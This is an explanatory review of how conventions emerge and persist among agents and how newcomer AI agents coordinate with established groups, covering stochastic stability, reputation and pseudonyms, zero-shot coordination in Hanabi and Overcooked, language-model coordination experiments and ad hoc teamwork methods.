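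Suppose ten agents all write cents, and a match earns each agent 1 on cents or 1.5 on dollars. A few of them then write dollars by mistake in the same period. An agent still writing cents has nine partners. If three of these write dollars, switching would earn it 4.5 over a full round of meetings, while staying with cents would earn 6. If four write dollars, switching would earn 6 and staying would earn 5. It therefore takes at least four simultaneous errors to move the group to dollars. Four may not be enough, because each agent that erred has only three partners writing dollars and will return to cents if it revises first.

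If all ten agents start out writing dollars, then after five errors an agent still writing dollars would earn 6 by staying and 5 by switching to cents. After six errors, it would earn 4.5 by staying and 6 by switching. The group needs at least six errors to leave dollars, the better convention, and at least four to leave cents, the worse one.

If each agent errs independently in 5% of periods, four or more of the ten err together about once in 1,000 periods, and six or more about once in 360,000. Given enough time, the group will switch back and forth, but it will write dollars more than 99% of the time. As errors become rarer, this share approaches 100%. Economists call such a convention stochastically stable.

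The convention that lasts need not be the one with the higher payoff. In Lewis's example, an agent that chooses the risky option alone loses 26. If ten agents all choose the risky option, a single error makes the safe option the better choice for everyone else, while switching from safe back to risky takes nine errors. The group therefore ends up earning 1 almost all the time, even though it could earn 3. This result depends on how agents learn. Weidenholzer reports a model by Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo in which agents copy whoever has been most successful and meet partners at random, and the higher-paying convention prevails.

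A population can also take too long to reach its long-run state for that state to matter. For a hundred agents to leave the cents convention, forty must err in the same period. At a 5% error rate, the chance of this is about 6 in 10²⁶ per period. If a period lasted one second, the expected wait would be tens of millions of times the age of the universe. In practice, such a population keeps whichever convention it started with.

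The prediction also depends on how errors arise, another weakness that Weidenholzer notes. Suppose agents err in 1% of periods while everyone writes cents, perhaps because the log is full of clear examples, but in 10% of periods while everyone writes dollars. Ten agents would then make the four errors needed to leave cents about once in 500,000 periods, and the six needed to leave dollars about once in 7,000, so cents, the worse convention, would last longer.

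For AI agents, the least realistic assumption is probably that errors are independent. If forty of a hundred agents run on one model, a single update from its supplier can produce all forty errors. The astronomical waiting time applies to forty independent errors and is little help in estimating how often suppliers make such updates.

### Change among neighbours

Large populations can change conventions much faster if each agent deals with only a few others. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines the outcome in a large population where anyone may meet anyone, but that errors and learning may plausibly determine it within a reasonable time if agents meet only a small set of neighbours.

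Suppose the hundred agents are arranged in a circle, and each deals only with its two neighbours and uses the same unit with both. A cents-writer with one dollar-writing neighbour earns 1 from its two meetings and would earn 1.5 by switching, so it switches when it next revises. Two adjacent dollar-writers will not switch back, because each has the other as a partner, and their block grows at both ends. The change can therefore start as soon as two adjacent agents write dollars by mistake, which happens in about a fifth of all periods at a 5% error rate. If every agent then revises in every period, the whole circle writes dollars within about fifty more periods, whereas under random mixing the wait is practically endless. A block of cents-writers in a circle of dollar-writers shrinks instead.

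A convention spreads quickly when the share of neighbours needed to make an agent switch is below one half, because one neighbour out of two is then enough. For dollars the share is 40%. For Lewis's risky option it is 90%, so that option cannot spread this way, and the safe option spreads through the circle instead. Local interaction therefore speeds up the move to the stochastically stable convention even when that convention has a lower payoff.

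The block's growth also depends on agents choosing whatever gives the highest payoff against their own partners. The first two dollar-writers average 0.75 per meeting, while cents-writers elsewhere in the circle average 1. An operator that compared average payoffs across the circle and copied the most successful agents would remove the dollar-writers before their block could grow.

Movement can help a minority too. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* simulates ordinary agents that adopt whichever behaviour has recently been more common around them, and a committed minority that never changes but can swap places with ordinary neighbours. In many configurations the minority always converted the whole population eventually, and mobility sped this up more than the other factors studied. Payoffs play no part in these simulations, so a worse convention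 would spread as easily as a better one.

Agents that dislike a convention can also leave. Weidenholzer describes models with several locations in which agents leave places with a safe but poorer convention and gather in places with a better one. If some agents cannot move, they keep the poorer convention, and both conventions can last. A new agent's prospects may therefore depend less on the whole population's convention than on which partners it gets and whether it can choose others.

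### Newcomers without a record

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied why newcomers may be distrusted even when their conventions match the group's. On the internet, people can often discard a bad reputation by registering under a new name. One woman, for example, gained sympathy in an online support group with invented stories, then moved on to other groups when its members found out. Since members cannot tell a genuine newcomer from a returning offender, they have a reason to distrust both.

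In the model, members of a large community meet in random pairs each period and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, a fraction *α* of members leaves permanently and an equal number of newcomers arrives, so members stay for 1/*α* periods on average. Everyone can see the full history of each name but not who is using it.

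If names are permanent, a simple rule supports full cooperation. Members cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous period, and defect against anyone who broke it. A member who breaks the rule gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next period if still present, so cheating brings no net gain on average as long as *α* is at most one half. If members can change names freely, an offender can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment.

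If everyone in the community threatened to defect forever after a single defection, one accident or one malicious member would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick found that a rule they call "paying your dues" handles such accidents. In a share *q* of periods, chosen at random, veterans defect against newcomers, who are expected to cooperate anyway. Otherwise, members in good standing cooperate.

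The dues have to be just large enough to deter a veteran from cheating and coming back under a new name. Suppose it does so, and returns in a period when dues apply. If it meets a veteran, it earns −1 instead of 1 and so loses 2. If it meets a newcomer, it loses 1, because it earns 1 where a veteran would have earned 2. A fraction *α* of members are newcomers when mistakes are rare, so the average loss is 2(1 − *α*) + *α*, or 2 − *α*. The cheat faces this loss only if it has not left the community, which has probability 1 − *α*, and only when dues apply. Setting the expected loss equal to the gain of 1 gives

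*q* = 1 / ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*))

If members stay for ten periods on average, *α* is 0.1 and *q* is about 0.58. A newcomer then earns about −0.05 in its first period, compared with 1 under full cooperation. It earns about 1.06 in each later period because it collects dues from others. Over an average stay, it earns about 0.53 less than the 10 it would have earned with permanent names. The average payoff in the community is 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 0.95, so the total loss is modest. But the newcomer's loss comes in its first period, and a newcomer that leaves after that period recovers none of it.

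Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other equilibrium can do substantially better when the population is large relative to the error rate and *α* is below 0.3. Veterans must be better off than newcomers by enough to make a clean name worth keeping. Having veterans defect against newcomers creates that difference with the least waste, because part of the newcomer's loss goes to the veteran. If newcomers and veterans both had to start with small, low-value exchanges, more of the benefit would be lost. The community could impose this loss on newcomers only after a period in which somebody defected, but that would rarely spare them, because in a large community somebody defects by accident in almost every period.

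Dues can take many forms. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and trust the other to reciprocate. New sellers on the auction site eBay might have to accept lower prices. An AI agent could have to work at a discount or submit to extra checks even if it is competent and honest. Dues are a kind of exclusion, but they also let established agents profit at the newcomer's expense.

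A community can avoid this mistreatment by charging an entry fee for every new name. It can then trust newcomers immediately, because cheats have to pay again to return. But a fee affects rich and poor members differently. Friedman and Resnick consider members who expect to stay for ten periods, some of whom value money a hundred times less than others. The fee would have to exceed about 111 units to deter the wealthy members from cheating, but the poorer members would gain at most 10 from joining. Returning the fees to the members would help less than it seems, because those who expect to leave early would not recover what they paid and others might stay only to collect.

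Their preferred remedy is a name that its owner cannot replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person one such name in each community, and members distrust anyone without one. Full cooperation is then possible again, apart from mistakes. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the name without learning which name belongs to whom. The intermediary still needs to know that the same person has not applied twice. The community also has to decide how many activities a name should cover, because wider coverage provides more accountability but less privacy.

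### Agents that can be copied or renamed

Free renaming is at least as realistic for AI agents as for people, since an operator can register the same program again under another name. The assumption of a full public history may suit an open marketplace that publishes every transaction, but it applies less widely because companies usually can't see each other's internal logs.

The model leaves out copying. Each player in it uses one name at a time and is matched with partners at random, but an operator with fifty copies of an agent can use fifty names at once. If agents can choose their partners, the copies can also cooperate with each other until all fifty have good records, without first accepting bad treatment from established agents. A community would then have to give less weight to good reports about an agent from others that might share its owner.

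An operator can also replace the model behind a name, and the old record may then no longer predict what the agent will do. A model that others already know well may also appear under a new name. Friedman and Resnick treat reputation as a reason to behave well, not as a sign of underlying ability. For AI agents it may be both, because the behaviour of other copies of a model gives some information about a new one. The new copy's instructions and memory may still make it act differently.

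The model also assumes that whoever cheats will care about the consequences. But an operator might create an agent for one task and delete it an hour later. Even a permanent name cannot deter such an agent from cheating, since cooperation in the model fails when *α* exceeds one half. The operator, however, may stay in business for years, and would lose future work if the record followed it from one agent to the next. Irreplaceable names have the same problem. An operator can get around a limit of one name per agent by making more agents, so the intermediary would have to allow one name per operator instead.

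## Experiments: agents trained apart and then paired

Two agents can fail to cooperate just because they learned their habits separately, even when neither has a bad reputation or an old convention to protect. Researchers study this by training agents apart and then pairing them, usually for single games. These experiments mostly vary how unfamiliar the partners are, not who is outnumbered or who arrives late.

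### Private codes in Hanabi

The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative game with 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards and sees their partner's hand but not their own. They try to play each colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's cards that have it. If either player plays a card out of order, the pair loses one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards played correctly, at most 25, but usually drops to zero if the players lose all three lives.

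Hints are scarce, so a pair scores more if each hint conveys more than its literal content. Early in training, an agent may happen to hint red slightly more often when its partner's second card is safe to play. The partner then gains by playing its second card after a red hint. This makes hinting red more useful when that card is safe, so the agent does it more often. Eventually a red hint may mean "play your second card", whichever cards are red. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives this rule as an example of the codes that agents develop in self-play.

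A code can match the five colours to the five card positions in 120 ways, and the rules of Hanabi favour none of them, so two training runs will usually end with different codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that used one colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run read the same hint as "play your second card". Agents trained with the paper's baseline method averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

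### Self-play and cross-play scores

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. In a two-player game, training run *i* produces a policy for each seat, *π*ᵢ¹ and *π*ᵢ². Let *J*(*a*, *b*) be the average total reward when policy *a* takes the first seat and policy *b* the second. The self-play return of run *i* is

SPᵢ = *J*(*π*ᵢ¹, *π*ᵢ²)

and the cross-play return of runs *i* and *j* is

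XPᵢⱼ = ½ [*J*(*π*ᵢ¹, *π*ⱼ²) + *J*(*π*ⱼ¹, *π*ᵢ²)]

The cross-play formula averages over the two ways of assigning the agents to player positions. A training method's self-play score is the average of SP over all its runs, and its cross-play score is the average of XP over all pairs of different runs.

Suppose ten runs of some method learn to exchange amounts, and five end up writing them in cents while the other five use dollars. Each agent earns 1 with its own copy, so the self-play score is 1. It matches only four of the nine other runs, so the cross-play score is 0.44.

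### Other-Play

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well at a first meeting with independently trained partners. In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues describe the problem as one facing several developers whose agents will have to work together in games that nobody can yet specify. The developers cannot agree on a strategy for each game in advance, but they can agree on a training method, and they must decide which one to use.

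The paper's simplest example has ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn something only if their choices match. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the levers that pay 1, but which one varies between training runs. A stranger who picks one of the nine at random has a one-in-nine chance of a match and earns 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the only one that both strangers can single out, so they do best to pull it and earn 0.9.

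Other-Play builds this reasoning into training. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers, and in Hanabi they are the 120 ways of rearranging the colours. At the start of each training game, the program randomly relabels the game for each agent, so one agent's red may be the other's blue, and training then continues as in self-play. Self-play maximises *J*(*π*¹, *π*²), whereas Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²)) over random relabellings *φ*.

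A code in which red means "play your second card" now scores poorly, because the partner may receive the red hint as a blue one. Choosing a lever worth 1 point also scores poorly, because relabelling makes the partner pull one of the nine such levers at random. Relabelling never changes the 0.9 lever, so both agents can still coordinate on it.

In two-player Hanabi, adding Other-Play to the original method raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding Other-Play together with an extra training task, in which agents predict which of their own cards are playable, raised the score to 22.07. The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Pairs that lost all their lives kept the points they had already scored.

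Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on a listed symmetry. One Other-Play agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code is the same for every colour, so rearranging the colours cannot disturb it, and a partner from another run may still not know it.

These scores come from different runs of one program, while real developers would each write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at face-down cards and move them into groups. They wrote 22 versions of an Other-Play program, trained each eight times, and kept the 11 that did well enough in self-play. Agents scored 4.89 with other runs of the same version and 4.85 with runs of different versions. In this game at least, the usual method of pairing runs of one program works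 as a substitute for pairing different programs. Every version used Other-Play, so the result does not extend to developers who choose different training methods.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning prevents arbitrary codes without needing a list of symmetries. *Off-Belief Learning* introduces the method with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name it. Alice can turn on a light or leave it off, neither of which affects the pair's reward. She can also remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can guess, which adds 10 if he is right and subtracts 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for 0.5.

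In self-play, the agents use the light and earn 10, but "on" means cat in half of the runs and dog in the other half. Agents paired across runs therefore earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise. If Bob does not know the code, guessing earns 0 on average, so he should decline to guess and take 0.5. Removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any sensible partner, so it is the best choice for agents that have not trained together.

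Off-belief learning finds this choice by treating the past differently from the future. It starts from a policy *π*₀ that acts at random and trains a new policy *π*₁ as follows.

1. The program learns to estimate the hidden state of the game, such as the agent's own cards, as if *π*₀ had chosen all past actions. A random player's red hint shows which cards are red and nothing else.
2. At each turn, the program draws a possible hidden state from this estimate.
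3. It simulates the agent's action from that state, and then the partner's reply, with the partner using *π*₁.
4. It adjusts *π*₁ toward the actions that do best in these simulations.

Training maximises the average reward when everyone plays *π*₁ from the hidden state *s* onward, with each possible *s* weighted by its probability P(*s* | *h*, *π*₀), where *h* is what the agent has seen so far. An agent therefore doesn't look for coded messages in its partner's past actions, but still expects competent play from now on. Both parts are necessary. If Alice expected Bob's future guesses to be random too, she would have no reason to remove the barrier and would end the game for a reward of 1. Agents did this when trained with a comparison method that made the same assumption.

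The paper proves that a given *π*₀ leads to a single *π*₁ when the other settings are fixed. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from errors in training. The developer can then repeat the procedure with *π*₁ in place of *π*₀. At this second level, an agent interprets past actions as those of a partner that shares useful facts, so conventions return, but they do so in the same order in every run. The scores below are for three-player Hanabi, where cross-play fills each seat from a different run.

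| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Other-Play** | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 1** | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 23.38 | 23.02 |

Level 1's score barely drops when it plays with strangers, but giving up conventions lowers its self-play score by more than three points. Most of that loss is gone by level 4.

Neither method would help a newcomer choose between cents and dollars. Other-Play treats swapping the two units as a symmetry, so every policy earns one half on average and training does not favor any of them. Off-belief learning is the same as self-play when the agents choose simultaneously and only once, because there are no past actions to interpret, so it could settle on either unit. Both methods help agents avoid depending on an arbitrary convention, but when incumbents already have one, the newcomer has to find out what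 it is.

### Measuring how much play depends on conventions

Fukushima and Puphal measure conventions more directly in Hanabi, since cross-play scores do not show which conventions agents used. Each time a player plays a card, their program calculates the exact probability that the card will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually fail.

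For example, the level-5 agents in off-belief learning often play a card immediately after a hint about its colour. Based only on the hint's literal meaning, these plays would fail 41.1% of the time. They actually fail only 0.8% of the time, a gap of 40.3 percentage points, because the agents also use colour hints to mark cards as playable. Across all plays, the gap rises from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Convention may not account for the whole gap, since a partner that tends to hint at playable cards would also produce one.

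In 425 games between people on a public website, the gap was 26.2 points. The people still scored lower than the level-5 agents, averaging 18.52 per game against 24.16. Most of the difference between the people's gap and the agents' comes from a move called the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to tell their partner to play another. When people played a card that nobody had hinted at, just after a colour hint about a different card, the literal chance of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. The agents hardly ever made such plays. The people belonged to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so other players may rely on conventions less.

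Fukushima and Puphal also blocked some of the level-5 agents' conventions to measure their value. When they stopped both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the score fell by 2.03 points. When they stopped only one player, it fell by 0.92. Many of the blocked plays came a turn later. Blocking eight narrower conventions one at a time produced drops that added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. A new agent that doesn't know one convention may therefore do little harm, because the information can reach it in another way, but an agent that knows none of them may do much more. A blocked agent only fails to respond, whereas an agent with different conventions may respond wrongly, which is how the self-play agents came to average 2.52.

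### Language models as strangers

Language models might seem less likely to have this problem because they have learned from much of the same text and could all find the same convention natural. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine small games, including the one with the cat and the dog. Some models chose each action from a written description of the game, while others wrote a complete policy as code in a single pass. Their instructions were to aim for high scores with independent partners.

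In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary and assigned "on" to the first option listed. GPT-5.2 then took the light to mean a dog and called that the natural convention. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points that removing the barrier guarantees. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually did remove it. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

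The policies written as code also relied on conventions that seemed obvious but differed from one policy to another. Some put the options in order and matched the cat to "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched the cat to "off". Alphabetical order can also produce mismatches because it depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but the German word for cat comes after the word for dog.

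As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents a short shared text telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions. The models that chose actions directly then consistently removed the barrier. But in games where partners could have worked out a convention during play, the text led these models to keep choosing the safe option. It also did little to help most of the policies written as code.

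In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues obtained much better results with newer models that could test and revise their code (*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*). Each model received the rules of a game and two hours to write a policy. It could run the policy against itself but never saw a policy from another run. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

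One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare dishes and often only one can see the order. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so cooks who misread each other's signals can finish below zero. The table gives average scores for one Overcooked V2 layout, where the cooks have to establish a signal during the game, and for the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory.

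| Method | Overcooked V2, self-play | Overcooked V2, cross-play | Yokai, self-play | Yokai, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary self-play training** | 145 | −81 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| **Other-Play** | 121 | −3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 161 | 155 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 174 | 172 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Coding agents had the best cross-play scores in all six Overcooked V2 layouts and all three versions of Yokai. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a varied population of partners, scored only 6 in the layout shown in the table. But one coding agent, Claude Opus 5, fell from 209 in self-play to 120 in cross-play in another layout. Weaker models also did much worse, with GPT-5.6 Luna scoring 8 in cross-play in the layout shown in the table.

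Policies from different companies' models also worked together. Across the Overcooked V2 and Yokai tests, these pairs scored higher than the best earlier method did when paired with other runs of itself. The strongest combination was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Shared training text may have helped, but the models had not simply memorised the answers. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts when asked. On one of two new layouts the researchers designed, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80 in self-play and 75 in cross-play, while ordinary self-play training scored 80 and 36.

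Many of the programs learned about their partners during a game. In one, the cook who sees the order places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the other cook uses. It repeats signals that worked and tries a different one if its partner does nothing. Another program considers 17 explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates how likely each one is after every delivery. Learning about a partner during a game resembles inferring a teammate's type, and off-belief learning does not do it. This is probably the most useful ability in these experiments for a newcomer, because the newcomer could also use it to learn a convention that incumbents already have.

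Better models and the chance to revise both contributed to the improvement over Hayler and colleagues' results. GPT-6 Astra beat the strongest earlier method in nine of ten game settings even when it wrote its policy in a single pass. In all 30 comparisons of models and games, revision improved on the first version that a coding agent tested. But the two papers used different games, and newer models don't always do better in Hayler and colleagues' game. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier there far less often than GPT-5.2 when it chose its actions directly. Many deployed agents, like those in the refund team, also act one step at a time from what they read, so the success of carefully tested programs may not carry over to them.

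### Human conventions supplied as text

In Hanabi, coding agents still trail agents trained over billions of steps of play. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is because it is hard to write code that tracks what a long history of hints implies. To test a situation closer to joining an established group, they gave the coding agents a written guide to the conventions of the H-group, a community of Hanabi players. They paired the agents with bots trained to imitate human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the H-group's rules. The table gives average scores in the two-player game.

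| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-imitating bots | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play with extra randomness** | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1, no guide** | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1, with guide** | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| **Network trained with Fable's policy** | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

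The agents in the first row were trained by self-play that strongly rewards varied actions. They cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other runs of the same method, but scored 4.41 with a partner that followed an existing community's conventions. Cross-play between agents trained in the same way is therefore a poor predictor of how a newcomer will fare in a group with its own conventions.

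With a written guide, Claude Fable 5.1 closed most of the gap, scoring 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the Will-Hanabi bot scores with its own copy. Agents also learned the finesse from the guide. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra gave the necessary hint in 0.35% of suitable situations without the guide and in 43% with it. Newcomers can therefore learn conventions built up over years of play from written documentation.

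The newcomer also has to be able to apply the conventions. The guide reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play score from 13.82 to 1.54. It also didn't help Claude Fable 5.1 when it played with the human-imitating bots. This may be partly because, as Fukushima and Puphal found, such bots keep the common conventions but lose the ones peculiar to human players, including the finesse.

The agent in the last row of the table combines the two approaches. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play and added a smaller reward for choosing the action that Claude Fable 5.1's program would have chosen. The network kept the program's conventions and learned to use them more skilfully.

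### Partners that prepared for each other

The coding agents did well with strangers partly because their instructions said that their partners would be independently written policies and warned them against private conventions. Chirra and colleagues also ran the Overcooked V2 tests with instructions to maximise the self-play score alone. More capable models then scored higher with their own copies, but their scores also fell more when they were paired with policies from other runs. More capable models did better at whichever of the two tasks they were given. A company that judges its agents only by how well they work with one another is in effect telling them to maximise self-play, and may get a team that is harder for a newcomer to join.

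In most of these experiments, the partner had also prepared. The Other-Play paper states this assumption and contrasts it with a robot joining an existing football team. Incumbents have practised with one another and have usually had no reason to prepare for the newcomer. The Will-Hanabi bot is the closest thing here to an incumbent, since it follows rules that a community had already established. But it is a fixed program in a single game, so it cannot show whether real incumbents would adjust to the entrant, refuse to play with it or adopt its habits.

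These studies also provide little evidence about the effect of being outnumbered. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* tested two copies of an agent with one human-imitating bot, and one agent with two copies of the bot, but reported only the average of the two arrangements. It did find that teams of three agents from different runs had more trouble than teams of two copies of one agent and a single stranger.

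In the game with the cat and the dog, suppose all the incumbents turn the light on for a cat and off for a dog, so that they earn 10 with each other. An entrant trained by self-play is equally likely to have learned this code or its opposite, so it earns either 10 or −10, an average of 0. An entrant trained with level 1 of off-belief learning removes the barrier when it plays as Alice, and earns 5 if the incumbent then names the animal it sees. When it plays as Bob, it sees only the light, so it declines to guess and earns 0.5. It averages 2.75 across the two roles. Its caution avoids the loss of 10, but it will keep earning about a quarter of what the incumbents earn until it learns what the light means.

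## Experiments: agents designed to join unknown teams

Research on ad hoc teamwork tries to build entrants that quickly learn things like what the incumbents' light means. It goes back at least to 2005, when Michael Bowling and Peter McCracken published a paper on "impromptu teams". In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never met, on tasks to which they can all contribute. They expected software agents to stay in use long after anyone could easily change them, so new agents would have to adapt to the old ones.

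### Replacing one member of a working team

Stone and colleagues also proposed a test for comparing two candidates. The tester draws a team that can do the task to a minimum standard, replaces one member at random with the first candidate, then repeats the task with the second candidate in the same place. After many rounds with different teams and tasks, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. In any team of three or more, the original members outnumber the candidate, an arrangement now known as visitor mode. The test compares the candidates with each other but not with the member they replaced, so it does not show what the team lost by the replacement.

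Mirsky and colleagues define the field by three assumptions. The newcomer shares a goal with its teammates, has had no chance to agree on roles or signals with them, and cannot change how they make decisions. Teammates may also have private goals, as long as these do not conflict with the shared one.

A newcomer that cannot change its teammates' rules can still influence what they do. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which two agents take turns choosing among three options with uncertain payoffs. Only the newcomer knows the average payoffs and can use the best option. Its teammate always picks whichever of the other two has paid more on average so far. Suppose the options pay 10, 8 and 5 on average, but the second has been tried only once and paid 4, while the third has averaged 5. The teammate will keep choosing the third. If the newcomer tries the second option once and gets 8, that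 option's average rises to 6 and the teammate switches to it. The newcomer gives up 2 by skipping the best option for one turn, and the team gains about 3 on each of the teammate's later turns.

### Recognising a teammate's type

Most ad hoc agents start with a list of types, each a complete description of how some teammate might act. The newcomer watches what its teammate does and updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule:

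P(type | actions) = P(actions | type) × P(type) / P(actions)

Here P(type) is the type's probability before the newcomer saw the actions, and P(actions) is the sum of P(actions | type) × P(type) over all types on the list. Suppose one type of football teammate passes left 90% of the time and another 30%, and the newcomer initially considers them equally likely. It then sees two passes to the left. The first type would produce these with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second with 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The first type's probability is now 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09), or 90%. The newcomer can choose its next move by simulating how the game would continue with each type and giving more weight to the more likely type.

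This goes wrong if the real teammate is not on the list. Suppose the teammate passes left 60% of the time. Each left pass multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 3, and each right pass divides them by 7. After 60 left passes and 40 right passes, the odds are about 150,000 to 1 in favour of the second type. The newcomer is almost certain that its teammate usually passes right, so it waits on the right and is on the wrong side 60% of the time. More observations only make it more certain, because the formula compares the types on the list with one another and doesn't measure how well any of them fits.

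In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues define a measure of how well an agent knows its teammates, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is equivalent to assuming every action is equally likely. The newcomer in this example scores about −0.1, so it would predict its teammate better if it had no list.

The same article presents PLASTIC, the classic system of this kind, which takes its types from teammates the agent has met before. One version, PLASTIC-Model, builds a model of each earlier teammate and uses these models to plan. The other, PLASTIC-Policy, learns a separate way of playing with each earlier team and then picks the one that best suits the current team. Mirsky and colleagues explain that it does this by finding the moment in its records of each earlier team that most resembles the current situation. It then compares what followed that moment with what happens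 next in the current game, and a close match makes that team more likely.

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unknown teams in a pursuit game and 7 in simulated robot football. Independent developers had written these teams without designing them to resemble the ones PLASTIC already knew. The teams were still similar enough for PLASTIC to adapt quickly. This is encouraging, but different programmers solving the same small problem may well arrive at similar solutions. There is less reason to expect similarity in arbitrary conventions, such as whether to use cents or dollars.

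### Changing teams and late arrivals

Early ad hoc agents usually joined a team whose membership then stayed the same, but in open ad hoc teamwork, teammates can enter and leave during the task. Arrasy Rahman and colleagues developed a method called graph-based policy learning for this setting. It represents the team as a network with one node for each agent present, predicts what each teammate will do, and estimates how the actions of each pair combine. The same calculation applies to every node and pair, so the agent does not need a new policy when the team grows or shrinks. In open teamwork, the designed agent usually stays while others come and go, so it is more like an incumbent than an entrant. In later work on N-agent ad hoc teamwork, a designer controls several team members at once, and their number can vary.

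*Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) varied when the newcomer arrived. Teams of three to five simulated robots tidied houses by finding misplaced objects and putting them away. The robots differed in height, battery life and whether they could pick things up. Another robot joined at the start, after 50 steps or after 100. The main version of this newcomer used GPT-4 to list possible jobs and rank them. It then announced its first choice and used its teammates' replies to decide whether to go ahead.

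The table shows how often teams run by language models put every object in its place, across 1,350 tasks. Without a newcomer, they succeeded 21.1% of the time.

| Newcomer's method | Joins at start | Joins at step 50 | Joins at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, checking with teammates** | 26.3% | 25.6% | 25.0% |
| **Simple fixed rules** | 23.1% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| **PLASTIC** | 21.5% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
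| **Random actions** | 21.1% | 21.1% | 21.1% |

The GPT-4 newcomer did 1.3 percentage points worse when it arrived late. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the team having already done more of the work. The second row supports this explanation, because a newcomer that just picked up any misplaced object it saw, if it could, also lost 1.3 points. If late arrivals had struggled with habits the team had formed in the meantime, I would expect the loss to depend more on how the newcomer dealt with its teammates. But the incumbents followed fixed policies, and an interface translated their messages for the newcomer, so such habits had little chance to matter in this experiment.

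Asking teammates helped the GPT-4 newcomer more than arriving early did. When it joined at the start, its success rate fell from 26.3% to 23.6% if it skipped the step of checking its plan against their replies. PLASTIC's poor result is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues had to adapt it to three-dimensional houses, where robots see only what is in front of them.

### Learning a convention from a few examples

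Newcomers could also study the incumbents before joining. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, gave an agent a few records of what incumbents did in particular situations and then trained it by self-play. Training maximised

average reward + *λ* × Σ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

where the sum runs over the records, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent's policy assigns to the recorded action *a* in situation *s*, and *λ* sets how much the records count. The first term teaches the agent to play well, and the second draws it toward the incumbents' way of playing.

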